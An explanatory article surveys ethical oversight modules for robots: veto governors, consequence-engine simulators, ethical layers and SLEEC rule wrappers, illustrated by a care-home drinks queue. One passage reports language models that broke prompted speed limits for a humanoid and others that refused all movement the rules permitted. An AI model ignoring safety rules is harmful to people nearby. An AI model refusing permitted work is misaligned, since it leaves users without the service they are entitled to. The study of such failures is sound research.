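# Rule-Based Ethical Oversight Modules for Robots: Real-Time Checks, Bias Detection, Logging and Resource Limits

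## What is an ethical oversight module?

An ethical oversight module is software that checks a robot's planned actions against written rules while the robot is running, and can block or replace actions that break them. The rules concern the treatment of people, such as whether the robot may pass on a patient's medical data or wake someone for lunch, and whom it should help first. The module is separate from the software that chooses the robot's actions, so people can read, test and change the rules without rebuilding the rest of the robot.

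### The decision loop

A robot repeatedly senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. This cycle is called the decision loop, and the planner is the part that chooses the action. In a delivery robot, the planner might pick "take water to room 12" from a list of open requests, and lower-level controllers would then turn that choice into movements of the wheels and arm. The oversight module checks the planner's choice against the rules, using whatever information it can read about the situation, but does not plan the robot's work.

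*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot for diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. The robot follows this division of labour. One component plans tasks and sends them to the programs that execute them. A second component checks nine social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules against the sensor readings. When a rule's condition holds, the second component sends its own tasks, which override those already in the plan.

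In *ROSMonitoring in Action*, Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) built a similar check for robots that run on ROS 2, a widely used robotics software platform. On a simulated robot arm with a wheeled base, their program let the base drive only when the arm was in a safe position, and refused new arm movements and gripper openings during driving. It passed permitted commands through as usual and returned a rejection for conflicting ones, without changes to the navigation software, the arm's planner or the controllers. The rules cover mechanical safety, not ethics, but the same mechanism would enforce an ethical rule just as well.

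Because the module is separate from the planner, it can check only the information that reaches it. If the planner passes on its choice of room 12 but not the reasons for it, the module cannot apply a rule about those reasons.

### A robot in a care home

Suppose a care home runs a robot that brings residents water and meals. Requests arrive by voice, often several at a time, and the robot chooses whom to serve first. It makes up to ten such decisions a second because new requests come in, corridors fill up and sensor readings change, though most of these decisions just confirm the one before. All of its software shares one Raspberry Pi-class board, a bare computer about the size of a bank card.

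When a resident with diabetes has low glucose, the robot serves her first. This difference in treatment is legitimate because the reason is relevant to who needs food soonest and a measurement supports it. De Sanctis and colleagues wrote a closely related rule for their robot, whose patients wear smartwatches that track glucose. If a patient wants food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why that is not possible, unless the patient's glucose is low, in which case it brings an approved snack and informs the nurse.

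Other residents speak with strong accents. The robot's speech recogniser gives their requests lower confidence scores, and the planner puts low-confidence requests at the back of the queue. The same few people therefore get their water last every day, for a reason unrelated to thirst, even though nobody wrote a rule against accents. The decision is biased because the confidence score acts as a proxy for accent, which is closely tied to where a person comes from.

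From the corridor the two cases look alike, since in both of them somebody has to wait while somebody else drinks.

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes a fictional but plausible setting in which humanoids carry coffee, linen and applesauce between rooms in public care homes in 2036. It also shows that a high success rate still allows many mistakes when a robot moves so often. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day.

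### Monitors, enforcers and fallback actions

A monitor observes a robot's behaviour and reports rule violations, while an enforcer changes the behaviour so that the robot complies. In the care home, a monitor would report that the residents with accents were waiting too long, and an enforcer would reorder the queue. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) makes the same distinction and describes enforcement as harder, because an enforcer has to anticipate what the system will do in order to prevent a violation, while a monitor can wait for the violation to happen.

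The field uses these terms more loosely. Paltrinieri and Ferrando use "monitor" for a component with two modes. In logging mode, it writes events to a file for later analysis. In filtering mode, it sends each event to a separate program that holds the rules and waits for the verdict before forwarding or blocking the command. Under the definitions above, the component is a monitor in logging mode and an enforcer in filtering mode. An ethical oversight module has to be an enforcer at least some of the time to be able to block commands.

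The fallback action is what the robot does when the module blocks the intended action or cannot check it. Paltrinieri and Ferrando's program returns a refusal when it blocks a command, because the software that sent the command would otherwise keep waiting for a reply. Physical robots need fallbacks too. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid falls over if it loses power, so its emergency stop has to run a controller that keeps it balanced and brings it to a stable posture. Under ethical rules, standing still is seldom neutral. If the module blocks an unfair queue for water and the robot then halts, nobody gets any. A better fallback might be to serve people in the order in which they asked, except where there is a medical reason not to.

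### What other safeguards cover

Robots already carry physical safety controllers, and these are much simpler than an ethical check. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common one, for robot arms that share a space with workers. A laser scanner measures the smallest distance d between the operator and the robot, and the arm moves at speed

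v = s(d) · v_nom,

where v_nom is its normal speed. The factor s(d) is 0 once the operator is inside an inner protective field with boundary d₀, and the arm stops. It is 1 when the operator is beyond the outer warning field with boundary d₁. Between the two it rises in a straight line:

s(d) = (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀).

The arm therefore runs at half speed when an operator is halfway between the boundaries. Speed changes with distance in a straight line partly because the safety assessor can understand that rule. Emergency stops are even simpler. In the design in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the robot stops when something breaks a light curtain or a person presses the button, and it does not move again until someone resets it by hand.

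The inputs to these functions are a distance, a light beam and a switch, none of which shows who a person is or how long they have waited. A robot could serve the same resident last every day and still satisfy all of these functions, as long as it moved slowly and kept a proper distance. An ethical module, in turn, can't replace a stop button. De Sanctis and colleagues leave severe physical problems in a patient to the robot's basic program, outside their ethical rules.

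When the planner is a trained model, its training is a second safeguard. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes two routes to ethical behaviour in machines. Designers can write down rules and build the decision procedure around them ("top-down"), or the machine can learn to tell right from wrong from examples or rewards ("bottom-up"). Bottom-up training changes which actions a model tends to propose, but it doesn't add a check on those proposals or produce a list of rules that an inspector could read.

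How reliably a language model follows safety rules in its instructions depends on the model. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, gave four language models the job of directing a humanoid robot, with five numerical safety rules in their instructions. One rule limited movement to 30% of full speed whenever a person was within a metre. Over 40 text-only sessions of 100 commands each, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash committed no or almost no violations, while GPT-4o-mini committed up to 13 in a session. Shortening the conversation history to save cost nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's average, from 3.8 to 7.2. The models also refused all movement where the rule allowed slow movement. Only Gemini consistently lowered the speed to the limit instead.

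These were small models from 2025 or earlier, and the rules were in the prompt rather than the training, so the counts are weak evidence of what a stronger model with well-trained values would do. The type of failure matters more here than the counts. A few lines of ordinary code that compare a distance with a threshold give the same result on the hundredth command as on the first. But such code can't apply an instruction like "do not hand the tool blade-first", which depends on the meaning of the scene rather than a sensor value. Bajrami and colleagues propose combining the two, with language models for judgements that depend on context and fixed monitors for hard limits. Some ethical rules, such as "serve a resident with low glucose first", can be reduced to a numerical check. A module made of fixed rules can enforce "treat residents with respect" only as far as somebody has spelled out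 what that means.

A human supervisor can understand a scene that no rule anticipated, but cannot keep up with ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) observed that autonomy moves people to later and later stages of a robot's decisions, and argued that the resulting need for moral enforcement extends beyond the battlefield to eldercare. A module can still involve the supervisor. Several of the rules for the rehabilitation robot end with an instruction to alert or inform the nurse, so that she handles only the cases that need a person.

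### What "real time" means

The module has to work in real time. *Introduction to Real-time Systems* (Kay, 2016), written for the designers of ROS 2, defines a real-time system as one that guarantees it will finish a given task by a given time, which is not the same as being fast. The deadline for an ethical check is the latest moment at which its result is still useful to the decision loop. According to IEEE's *Real-time systems*, a result that arrives after its deadline counts as incorrect, however accurate it is.

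At its full rate of ten decisions a second, the care-home robot has 100 milliseconds for each decision. If sensing and planning take 70 of them, the ethical check has 30. A checking program that always takes 25 milliseconds is a real-time check because it always meets this deadline. A program that normally takes 5 milliseconds but takes 200 once in a thousand runs is not, even though it is far faster on average, because it misses the deadline about every hundred seconds.

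Delay can come from the robot's software platform as well as from the module's own code. Casini, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* that the platform's default scheduler collects a batch of ready jobs, runs each to completion, and only then looks for new ones. A check that becomes ready just after the scheduler collects a batch must wait for every job in it, including those of lower priority. Even a short check can therefore finish late, so the time that matters is the total from the sensor reading to the movement.

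Kay distinguishes hard real-time systems from soft ones. In a hard system, such as an autopilot, one missed deadline counts as a failure of the system. In a soft system, such as a video player, lateness only lowers the quality. Firm systems fall in between, treating a late result as invalid but continuing to run. An ethical check on a robot's drinks round seems to be firm, because a late verdict can't prevent a delivery the robot has already made, but the robot can carry on if it has a fallback action ready. Deadlines also vary in length. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, note that a system that has to prevent an accident must react at once, whereas one that advises a committee would have minutes.

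A module's overhead is the extra time, memory or energy the robot uses because of it. Paltrinieri and Ferrando found that the time their program added grew roughly in proportion to the number of commands, as long as the commands were of the same kind. They could not give a single figure for the time added per command, because it rose with longer results and with more connections between programs. On a small board that also runs a speech recogniser, the module and the robot's other software compete for the same processor.

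### Where the idea comes from

Machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, developed into a research field in the mid-2000s. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of agent, using terms that are still in use. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, such as a cash machine that has to pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what it should do. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult does.

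The speed controller from the factory is an implicit agent. The roboticist Alan Winfield uses nearly the same case in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), where a robot halts when a person steps in front of it. An oversight module is an attempt at an explicit agent, though how explicit is debatable. Moor expected such an agent to interpret its principles and resolve conflicts between them, and a fixed list of rules with a few exceptions does only a little of that. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), he allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit may in some cases be "only a matter of degree", which is probably the right way to see these modules.

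Researchers also disagree on whether an explicit agent must be able to justify its choices. Winfield classed his own robot as explicit because it simulated the consequences of its possible next actions and used rules about harm to choose among them, although it could not justify its choice afterwards. Dennis and Fisher interpret Moor as requiring that justification. They trace the first working system to Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose "ethical governor" of the late 2000s could block an autonomous weapon's use of lethal force.

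A care home can leave the philosophical question open, but it has a practical interest in the justification. It needs the module to stop wrong actions, such as sending the residents with accents to the back of the queue. The module should also leave legitimate actions alone, because evening out every difference in treatment would make the woman with low glucose wait her turn. Finally, it should keep a record from which someone who was not there can work out why one resident drank before another. Engineers call a recorder that does this an ethical black box.

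## Where does the check sit in the robot's decision loop?

Researchers have placed oversight modules in a robot's decision loop in three main ways. Some modules can veto the chosen action just before the robot carries it out. Others simulate several candidate actions before the robot settles on one. A third kind wraps around the whole robot and responds to changes in the situation with tasks of its own. The placement determines what information the module receives and what the robot can do after the module rejects an action.

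To compare the arrangements, suppose that these requests are open in the care home:

| Room | Time since the request | Speech recogniser's confidence | Resident's glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 minutes | high | normal |
| 3 | 1 minute | high | low |
| 7 | 40 minutes | low, because of an accent | normal |

The planner serves high-confidence requests first, in order of arrival, and does not use the glucose readings. Its queue is therefore room 12, room 3, room 7. A fair queue would start with room 3, for the medical reason, then room 7, where the resident has waited longest.

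### A veto just before the action

The earliest ethical modules sat between the software that chose an action and the hardware that carried it out. Ronald Arkin's group put its ethical governor there in 2009, and named it after the governor of a steam engine, which keeps the engine within set limits. The ethical governor checked only an autonomous weapon's use of lethal force.

The governor first turned sensor readings, mission data and the proposed action into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then tested these against a list of constraints. Each constraint was a prohibition or an obligation, with a logical condition for the software and a description in ordinary language for the operator. Call the prohibitions F₁ to Fₙ and the obligations O₁ to Oₘ, each of them true when its condition holds. The governor permitted force only if

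¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₙ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ),

that is, if no prohibition applied and at least one obligation did. Refusal was the default, since force that no rule prohibited still needed a rule that required it. Even then, as Dennis and Fisher describe, the governor went on to look for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position that would do the least collateral damage. If every combination did more damage than the target's importance justified, it refused after all.

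After a refusal, the weapon stayed unused and the aircraft resumed its mission. The governor also reported the failed constraint to the planning software and the operator, so that either could change the plan.

Arkin's group demonstrated this on a simulated unmanned aircraft whose controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the enemy soldiers were attending a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a weapon release position that spared both buildings, though it might have killed the people in the taxi. The logic ran as designed in these scenarios, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform on a real battlefield. Dennis and Fisher point out that the work assumed targets were identified accurately, and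 that the scenarios supplied this information in advance.

A care robot needs a more permissive version of the logic. If every delivery required an obligation, the robot could not bring anyone a glass of water unless a rule required it. The care home would keep the prohibitions and drop the second half of the formula, which requires an obligation.

One rule might prohibit serving anyone else while a resident with low glucose has an open request. The planner proposes room 12, the governor blocks the delivery and reports the reason, and the planner moves on to room 3. This works because the governor receives the glucose reading, which the planner does not use, and because room 3 was already next in the queue.

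Room 7 is harder because a delivery to room 12 harms nobody by itself. The governor needs a second prohibition, such as "do not serve anyone else while a resident has waited more than 30 minutes". That rule blocks the delivery to room 12 but doesn't send the robot to room 7 with water. A planner that can use the reported reason would select room 7 next, but one that just resubmits its first choice would leave the robot standing in the corridor while all the remaining residents wait.

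In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues describe this as a general limit of the design. A layer that only moderates can evaluate just the behaviour the normal controller proposes, so it cannot select the right action if the controller never proposes it.

### From veto to intervention

The healthcare version of the governor removed the veto. Shim and Arkin (2015), in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, designed it for people with early-stage Parkinson's disease, who can lose control of their facial muscles. This makes it hard for caregivers to read a patient's feelings, which harms the relationship. The robot is present during their conversation, and its governor checks how the people behave instead of what the robot plans to do.

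Shim and Arkin kept the step that turns sensor data into logical statements much the same, but replaced the constraints with if-then rules, each with an extra field for the response. The original governor could only grant or refuse permission to fire, whereas their version had to choose among several kinds of intervention, and otherwise let the conversation continue.

The six rules are based on clinical manuals. Four prohibit yelling, foul language, interrupting and withdrawn silence, and the other two require that the patient stay until the session ends and that everybody remain safe. The yelling rule shows how much work it takes to turn a word into something a sensor can measure. The robot measures the patient's average volume α during the first few minutes. It then counts speech as yelling if the volume stays above α + τ for longer than a set time, where τ is a margin the designers find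 by experiment. Using each patient's own average keeps the robot from mistaking a naturally loud voice for an angry one. To avoid similar mistakes, the interruption rule ignores overlapping speech such as "uh-huh".

Shim, Arkin and Michael Pettinati later put the governor on a NAO, a small humanoid robot, and filmed it in four scenarios: an angry outburst, withdrawal, an attempt to leave and a safety problem. They showed the videos to people aged 60 or older and interviewed them about the robot's responses, according to Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*. The robot always addressed the patient. According to *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020), the interviews indicated that people might not prefer this kind of correction, and that a subtle signal that leaves the caregiver to resolve the problem would be better.

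Shim and Arkin wanted to protect the dignity of both the patient and the caregiver, but five of their six rules apply only to what the patient does. A caregiver who shouted would trigger none of those five, even though the microphones would pick up the shouting. A module can therefore have the data it needs and still miss unethical behavior because nobody wrote a rule for it.

### Simulation before the action

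A veto depends on facts about the present situation, but Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory wanted a robot to act on what would probably happen next. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes the group's "consequence engine", a simulator inside the robot that models the robot, its surroundings and any people or other robots nearby. The engine runs alongside the normal controller. It simulates each action the robot could perform next and passes the predicted outcome to an evaluator. It sends its recommendations to the controller only after it has tested every action.

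The group's ethical robots scored each action on three measures. As Dennis and Fisher explain, these were how near any human would come to danger, how near the robot itself would come to it, and how far the robot would still be from its goal. If h(a), r(a) and g(a) stand for how well action a does on each, the score is a weighted sum,

score(a) = w₁·h(a) + w₂·r(a) + w₃·g(a),

and the robot performs the action with the highest score. The weights put human safety ahead of the robot's own.

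Winfield's group first tested the simulator for ordinary safety on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One e-puck with a consequence engine had to cross a corridor where five others moved about using only simple obstacle avoidance. The engine assumed that each of the five would keep its speed and direction unless something blocked it, and updated their positions every half-second. The e-puck took a slightly longer route, but the chance that another robot would come within its safety radius fell to zero.

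The group ran the ethical experiments first with e-pucks and then with NAOs, adding a danger zone and a robot that played a person walking towards the zone. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes the NAO design, which puts the simulator in a separate layer that evaluates the robot's behaviour before it happens. In five NAO trials, the ethical robot reliably left its own path and crossed that of the "person", who stopped to avoid a collision. The ethical robot then continued to its goal.

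Next, the group sent two "humans" towards danger at once, with the ethical robot midway between the danger zones and no rule about whom to save first. In three of five NAO trials, the robot set off towards one and then turned to the other. The e-pucks had done the same. Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive" and attributes this partly to the engine, which re-evaluated continuously and allowed a new choice about once a second.

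The same thing could happen in a care home if two equally urgent requests came from opposite ends of a corridor. At ten decisions a second, small changes in a sensor reading could turn the robot round again and again. One remedy is to have the robot keep its current task unless another scores better by a clear margin.

Apart from this, the simulator handles the three open requests well. Suppose each delivery takes four minutes. If the robot goes to room 12 first, the woman in room 3 waits at least eight minutes for food. If it goes to her first, she waits four. Each delivery it makes before room 7 adds four minutes to a 40-minute wait. A score that gives a large weight to low glucose and a smaller one to long waits would send the robot to room 3 and then to room 7. There is no veto in the strict sense, because the robot passes over a bad option only when a better one scores higher.

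This only works if a delivery to room 7 is among the options. The e-puck version could test every possible action because the group had divided the arena into a grid. The NAO version tested only a limited set of actions supplied by the robot's controller. If the care-home planner passes on only its top two choices and room 7 isn't one of them, the simulator never tests a delivery there. And if the speech recogniser missed the request, the simulation will show nobody waiting in room 7.

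A simulator of moving bodies can't predict some harms. Dennis and Fisher note that simulation suits questions of safety but doesn't work well for establishing risks to free will, and is probably not sufficient for privacy within small groups such as families and health workers. Winfield's group took a small step towards respecting free will. In some of its experiments, the ethical robot called out "danger!" and let the other robot walk on if it replied that it had understood.

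### A layer that makes its own plans

Bremner and colleagues, including Winfield, extended the consequence engine so that the ethical layer could propose actions as well as judge them. Many robot controllers have three layers. In the care home, the top one would set a goal such as "serve the afternoon drinks", the middle one would break it into tasks such as "take water to room 12", and the bottom one would turn each task into movements. The team placed the ethical layer between tasks and movements, where it works as follows:

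1. The robot's controller sends the ethical layer one or more proposed tasks.
2. A simulation module predicts how each of them would turn out.
3. A decision module looks for a task that keeps the person far enough from danger. If there is none, a planner module devises new tasks, which the simulation module also tests.
4. The decision module compares all the tasks and sends the best one to the layer that controls the movements.

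A fourth module, the ethical black box, logs the results of each step with a time stamp.

The team could instead have made the robot's controller list every possible task, as in the e-puck version. They decided against it because real settings rarely have so few options, and because changing the controller would mean losing a main benefit of a separate layer, that engineers can test it on its own.

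The decision module is written in a belief-desire-intention style. It keeps explicit lists of its beliefs (information about the world, which may be wrong), desires (long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing), and applies written rules to them. This makes its reasoning easier to follow than a single score, because someone reading a total of 0.7 can't tell whether the robot put a person at risk or just took a longer route.

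Instead of adding up the measures, the module compares tasks on the most important one and goes on to the next only in case of a tie. The team used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as their test code, purely because they are simple and well known. Human safety therefore came first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. Two tasks tie when both are good enough. For a measure m on which lower values are better, with a threshold θ, task a beats task b if

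m(a) < θ ≤ m(b), or θ ≤ m(a) < m(b).

If only one of the two tasks is good enough, it wins. If neither is, the one that comes closer wins. The thresholds also keep small changes in the sensor readings from affecting the robot's behaviour too much.

In the care home, the first measure could be the time until a resident with low glucose gets food, with a threshold of five minutes. Going to room 3 first takes four minutes, while every other choice takes at least eight, so the module picks room 3 without using the remaining measures. After that delivery, nobody with low glucose is waiting, so rooms 7 and 12 tie and the module compares them on the second measure, the longest wait. The resident in room 7 will have waited 48 minutes if the robot goes there next, or 52 if it goes to room 12 first. Both waits are far too long, but 48 minutes is shorter, so the module picks room 7. The planner module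 would have added room 7 to the options even if the robot's own planner had left it out.

Extra options are easy to produce when the list of rooms is short. In the laboratory, the planner module generated three points where the robot could intercept the "person", starting with the earliest it could reach in time. The team designed this method for the experiment and acknowledge that it does not generalise well.

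Five experiments used two NAO robots, an ethical robot and one that stood in for a person, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with one object marked as dangerous and one marked as safe. The ethical robot walked about twice as fast as the "person". When its own task led to the dangerous object, it went to the safe one instead, but it walked to the dangerous one if the "person" ordered it to. When the "person" headed for the dangerous object, the ethical robot intercepted it first and carried out any other order afterwards. The last experiment added a rule that favoured points where the ethical robot would have time to wait, and it then met the "person" head-on instead of from the side.

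The team describe one representative trial for each experiment. The results show that the layer could produce and choose a protective action that the controller had never proposed. Four external cameras supplied all the positions, so the experiments did not test how the layer would cope with a robot's own imperfect sensors.

The team also checked the decision module with a model checker, a program that works through every possible combination of inputs. With two tasks to compare, it confirmed in under a minute that the module always followed the order of the laws. With three, the team stopped the first attempt after a week. They then added the assumption that the comparisons were consistent, so that if task a ranks above b and b ranks above c, a also ranks above c. With this assumption, each proof took about three days.

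Such a proof covers the step from beliefs to choice, but not whether the beliefs are true. If the speech recogniser has mistaken the request from room 7 for background noise, the module will hold the false belief that nobody there is waiting and will send the robot elsewhere, even though its reasoning is valid.

### A wrapper around the whole robot

SLEEC@run.time, the 2026 system behind the rehabilitation robot for diabetes patients, runs without waiting for a proposal from the planner. It follows a standard pattern for software that adapts while it runs: monitor, analyse, plan and execute, using shared knowledge. Here, that knowledge is a set of SLEEC rules that a computer can run. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three components.

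The monitor collects the robot's sensor data and translates them into the conditions that the rules use. For example, a reading of 26 °C or more becomes "the room is too warm". Unlike the monitors discussed so far, it does not check for violations. When a condition changes, the enforcer runs the rules to determine which obligations now apply. The executor translates each obligation into tasks and sends them to the behaviour manager, the robot's own task planner, which gives them priority over the old tasks once the robot can safely switch.

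A change in the situation triggers the check, so the wrapper can prompt an action that the planner never considered. The wrapper also has no separate veto step. When someone without authorisation asks the rehabilitation robot for a patient's medical data, a single rule requires the robot to withhold the data and give an explanation instead.

The wrapper's weak point is that it relies on the robot to carry out its requests. Arkin's governor sat between the controller and the weapon and could block commands. The SLEEC@run.time executor has no direct control over the motors, so it sends requests through the robot's normal interfaces, and a faulty behaviour manager could ignore them. De Sanctis and colleagues' definitions allow for this. They call the robot's situation "ethics-respectful" when no rule applies, and "ethics-critical" when a rule applies and the robot can still put things right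 by meeting the obligation. The situation is "ethics-disregarding" when the robot can no longer put things right, which can happen because it fails to carry out an obligation or because the rules are incomplete.

Incomplete rules are harder to handle because the enforcer cannot detect them. If no rule mentions waiting times, the 40-minute wait in room 7 triggers nothing, and the enforcer cannot distinguish it from a situation without problems.

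To test the system, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random combinations of conditions. A program on a small wheeled robot simulated the robot's perceptions, and the enforcer, running on a separate workstation, returned the expected obligation every time. This is good evidence that the software applies its nine rules correctly. The test provides little evidence about perception, which the program bypassed, or about whether nine rules are enough. The team also demonstrated one rule on ARI, a full-size humanoid. Depending on the conditions, ARI showed a patient the next exercise or asked how the patient wanted to continue. That prototype did not yet support the time limits that some rules contain.

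In the care home, the monitor would detect the low glucose reading from room 3, and a rule would require the robot to serve that resident next, whatever the planner had proposed. A second rule could require it to serve anyone who has waited more than 30 minutes. The home could add this rule after buying the robot, because the system accepts a new set of rules while the robot is running, without changing the planner.

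For these reasons, a wrapper seems the best fit for the care home. Its main job is to make sure the robot does certain things, such as bringing food to a resident with low glucose, which a veto is poorly suited to do. A small veto just before the motors would still be worth having for the few actions the robot must never perform, since it works even when the behaviour manager fails.

The wrapper does not correct biased input, though, because SLEEC@run.time gets its conditions through the robot's own perception, which in the care home includes the speech recogniser. If the recogniser gives the request from room 7 a low score but records it, the waiting-time rule still works. If it discards the request, the rule's clock never starts. The module therefore needs a signal from before the bias enters, such as the time the microphone picked up a voice in room 7, or a call button beside the bed.

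## How are ethical rules written so that a robot can run them?

A rule that a robot can run consists of conditions the robot can sense and obligations it can carry out. For example, a robot can run "If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute" if it has a screen and a camera that recognises exercise. People who write SLEEC rules start from broad principles and refine them into specific rules like this one.

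That sentence begins rule S2, one of the rehabilitation robot's nine rules. S2 shows each step from principle to program, and how a rule that looks sensible can still give the wrong order.

### From a principle to a rule

Many SLEEC projects, including this one, follow a method that Beverley Townsend of York Law School and her colleagues published in 2022. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users agree on the principles that matter for the robot and list what it can do. For each ability that is relevant to a principle, they write a default rule. They then look for situations in which the default would go wrong, add exceptions, and repeat this until nobody raises a new concern.

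*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate step in which the group picks something concrete to stand for each principle. In its example, a home robot finds its user on the floor. Respect for autonomy is represented by whether the user agrees to a call for help, which the robot can check with speech recognition. The process can also change the robot's design, since privacy may require removing a camera and a duty of care may require adding a way to alert staff. If the group can't find compatible abilities and rules, Calinescu and colleagues consider cancelling the project a good outcome.

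For S2, the starting principle was beneficence, which means doing the patient good. The robot can count repetitions with its camera and show exercises on its tablet, so the default obligation is to keep the training going. Three hedge clauses limit it:

| Part of the rule | Condition | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Default | C₀: it is training time and the patient is not exercising | O₀: show the next exercise after one minute |
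| Hedge clause 1 | C₁: the patient did too few repetitions | O₁: encourage the patient |
| Hedge clause 2 | C₂: the robot has already encouraged the patient | O₂: ask on the screen how the patient wants to go on |
| Hedge clause 3 | C₃: the exercises have caused a physical problem | O₃: tell the patient that the session is suspended, and alert the nurse |

De Sanctis and colleagues recorded which principles each clause serves and which it sacrifices. Asking the patient gives up some of the exercise's benefit to protect autonomy and dignity, while suspending the session gives up more of that benefit to prevent harm.

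### What "unless" means

A program needs one exact meaning for "unless", but everyday English doesn't supply one. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, discuss the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Many people would conclude that Ana stays away if she is in Rome. But a speaker can add "though she may still join remotely from there" without contradiction, so the sentence only covers the case where she is not in Rome. In logical notation, "φ unless ψ" is written ¬ψ → φ, which means that φ holds if ψ is false.

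SLEEC rules add "in which case", which covers the other half:

φ unless ψ in which case χ = (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ).

The general form of a rule with two hedge clauses is: if C₀ then O₀, unless C₁ in which case O₁, unless C₂ in which case O₂. To translate it, Troquard and colleagues put each hedge clause inside the one before it:

if C₀ then (O₀ unless C₁ in which case (O₁ unless C₂ in which case O₂)).

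Working through the brackets gives three plain statements:

(C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀) ∧ (C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁) ∧ (C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ → O₂).

The result for every combination is:

| C₀ | C₁ | C₂ | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | either | either | nothing under this rule |
| true | false | false | O₀ |
| true | false | true | O₀ |
| true | true | false | O₁ |
| true | true | true | O₂ |

In the third row, the condition of the last hedge clause is true, but the robot still follows the default because a later hedge clause takes effect only if all the earlier conditions also hold.

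This works well for the example that Troquard and colleagues took from Townsend's group. A robot opens the curtains when asked. If the user is undressed, it refuses and explains why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it opens them anyway. Distress matters only when the user is undressed, because its only effect is to lift the refusal.

### A patient in pain

With the same nesting, rule S2 becomes this short program:

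```
if it is training time and the patient is not exercising:
    if the patient did enough repetitions:
        show the next exercise after 1 minute
    else if the robot has not yet encouraged the patient:
        encourage the patient
    else if the patient has no physical problem:
        ask on the screen how to go on
    else:
        suspend the session and alert the nurse
```

The program checks for physical problems last. Suppose a patient completes all ten repetitions and hurts a knee on the last one. C₀ and C₃ are true, but C₁ is false, so the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient instead stops at six because of the knee, the robot first encourages them to continue. It alerts the nurse to an injured patient only if the patient has done too few repetitions, has already been encouraged and is still not exercising, which is one of the four possible combinations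 of C₁ and C₂.

De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would respond in proportion, avoid interrupting the session unnecessarily, and distinguish a passing lack of motivation from a real physical issue. They leave severe problems to the robot's main mission logic.

This division of labour makes sense for real emergencies, because a robot that sees a patient collapse should call for help straight away, whatever its ethical rules contain. But the reply doesn't cover milder problems. A sore knee may be too minor to trigger an emergency routine, yet it is a good reason not to start the next exercise. The argument about motivation doesn't help either, because a patient who has finished every repetition has shown no lack of motivation.

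Tasks from the ethical rules also override the robot's own plan, which creates a technical problem. If the mission logic is set to pause the session because of the knee, S2 can still trigger the next exercise. To prevent this, the mission logic would have to end "training time" as soon as it detected a problem, so that S2 no longer applied, or be able to override the ethical rules. De Sanctis and colleagues describe neither solution.

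### The same words with another meaning

A group at the University of York reads a list of hedge clauses differently, so that the last one whose condition is true always takes precedence. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, give the example of a firefighting drone. When its camera starts, the drone must sound an alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home, unless the temperature is above 35 °C. In their translation, the program checks the temperature first. If it is above 35 °C, the rule requires nothing, whether or not anybody is nearby.

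The difference comes down to where the brackets go. The York reading corresponds to

if C₀ then ((O₀ unless C₁ in which case O₁) unless C₂ in which case O₂),

and it changes just one row of the truth table: when C₁ is false and C₂ is true, the robot must do O₂ instead of O₀. Troquard and colleagues mention this bracketing in a footnote as a possible alternative. Their argument about Ana settles what a single "unless" means, but it doesn't decide between the two ways of combining several. The curtain example can't decide it either, because the default and the last exception both open the curtains, so both readings give the same result in every case.

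The two readings are easy to confuse. De Sanctis and colleagues introduce their semantics by saying that the last hedge clause takes priority over the others, which sounds like the York reading, but their program also requires all the earlier conditions.

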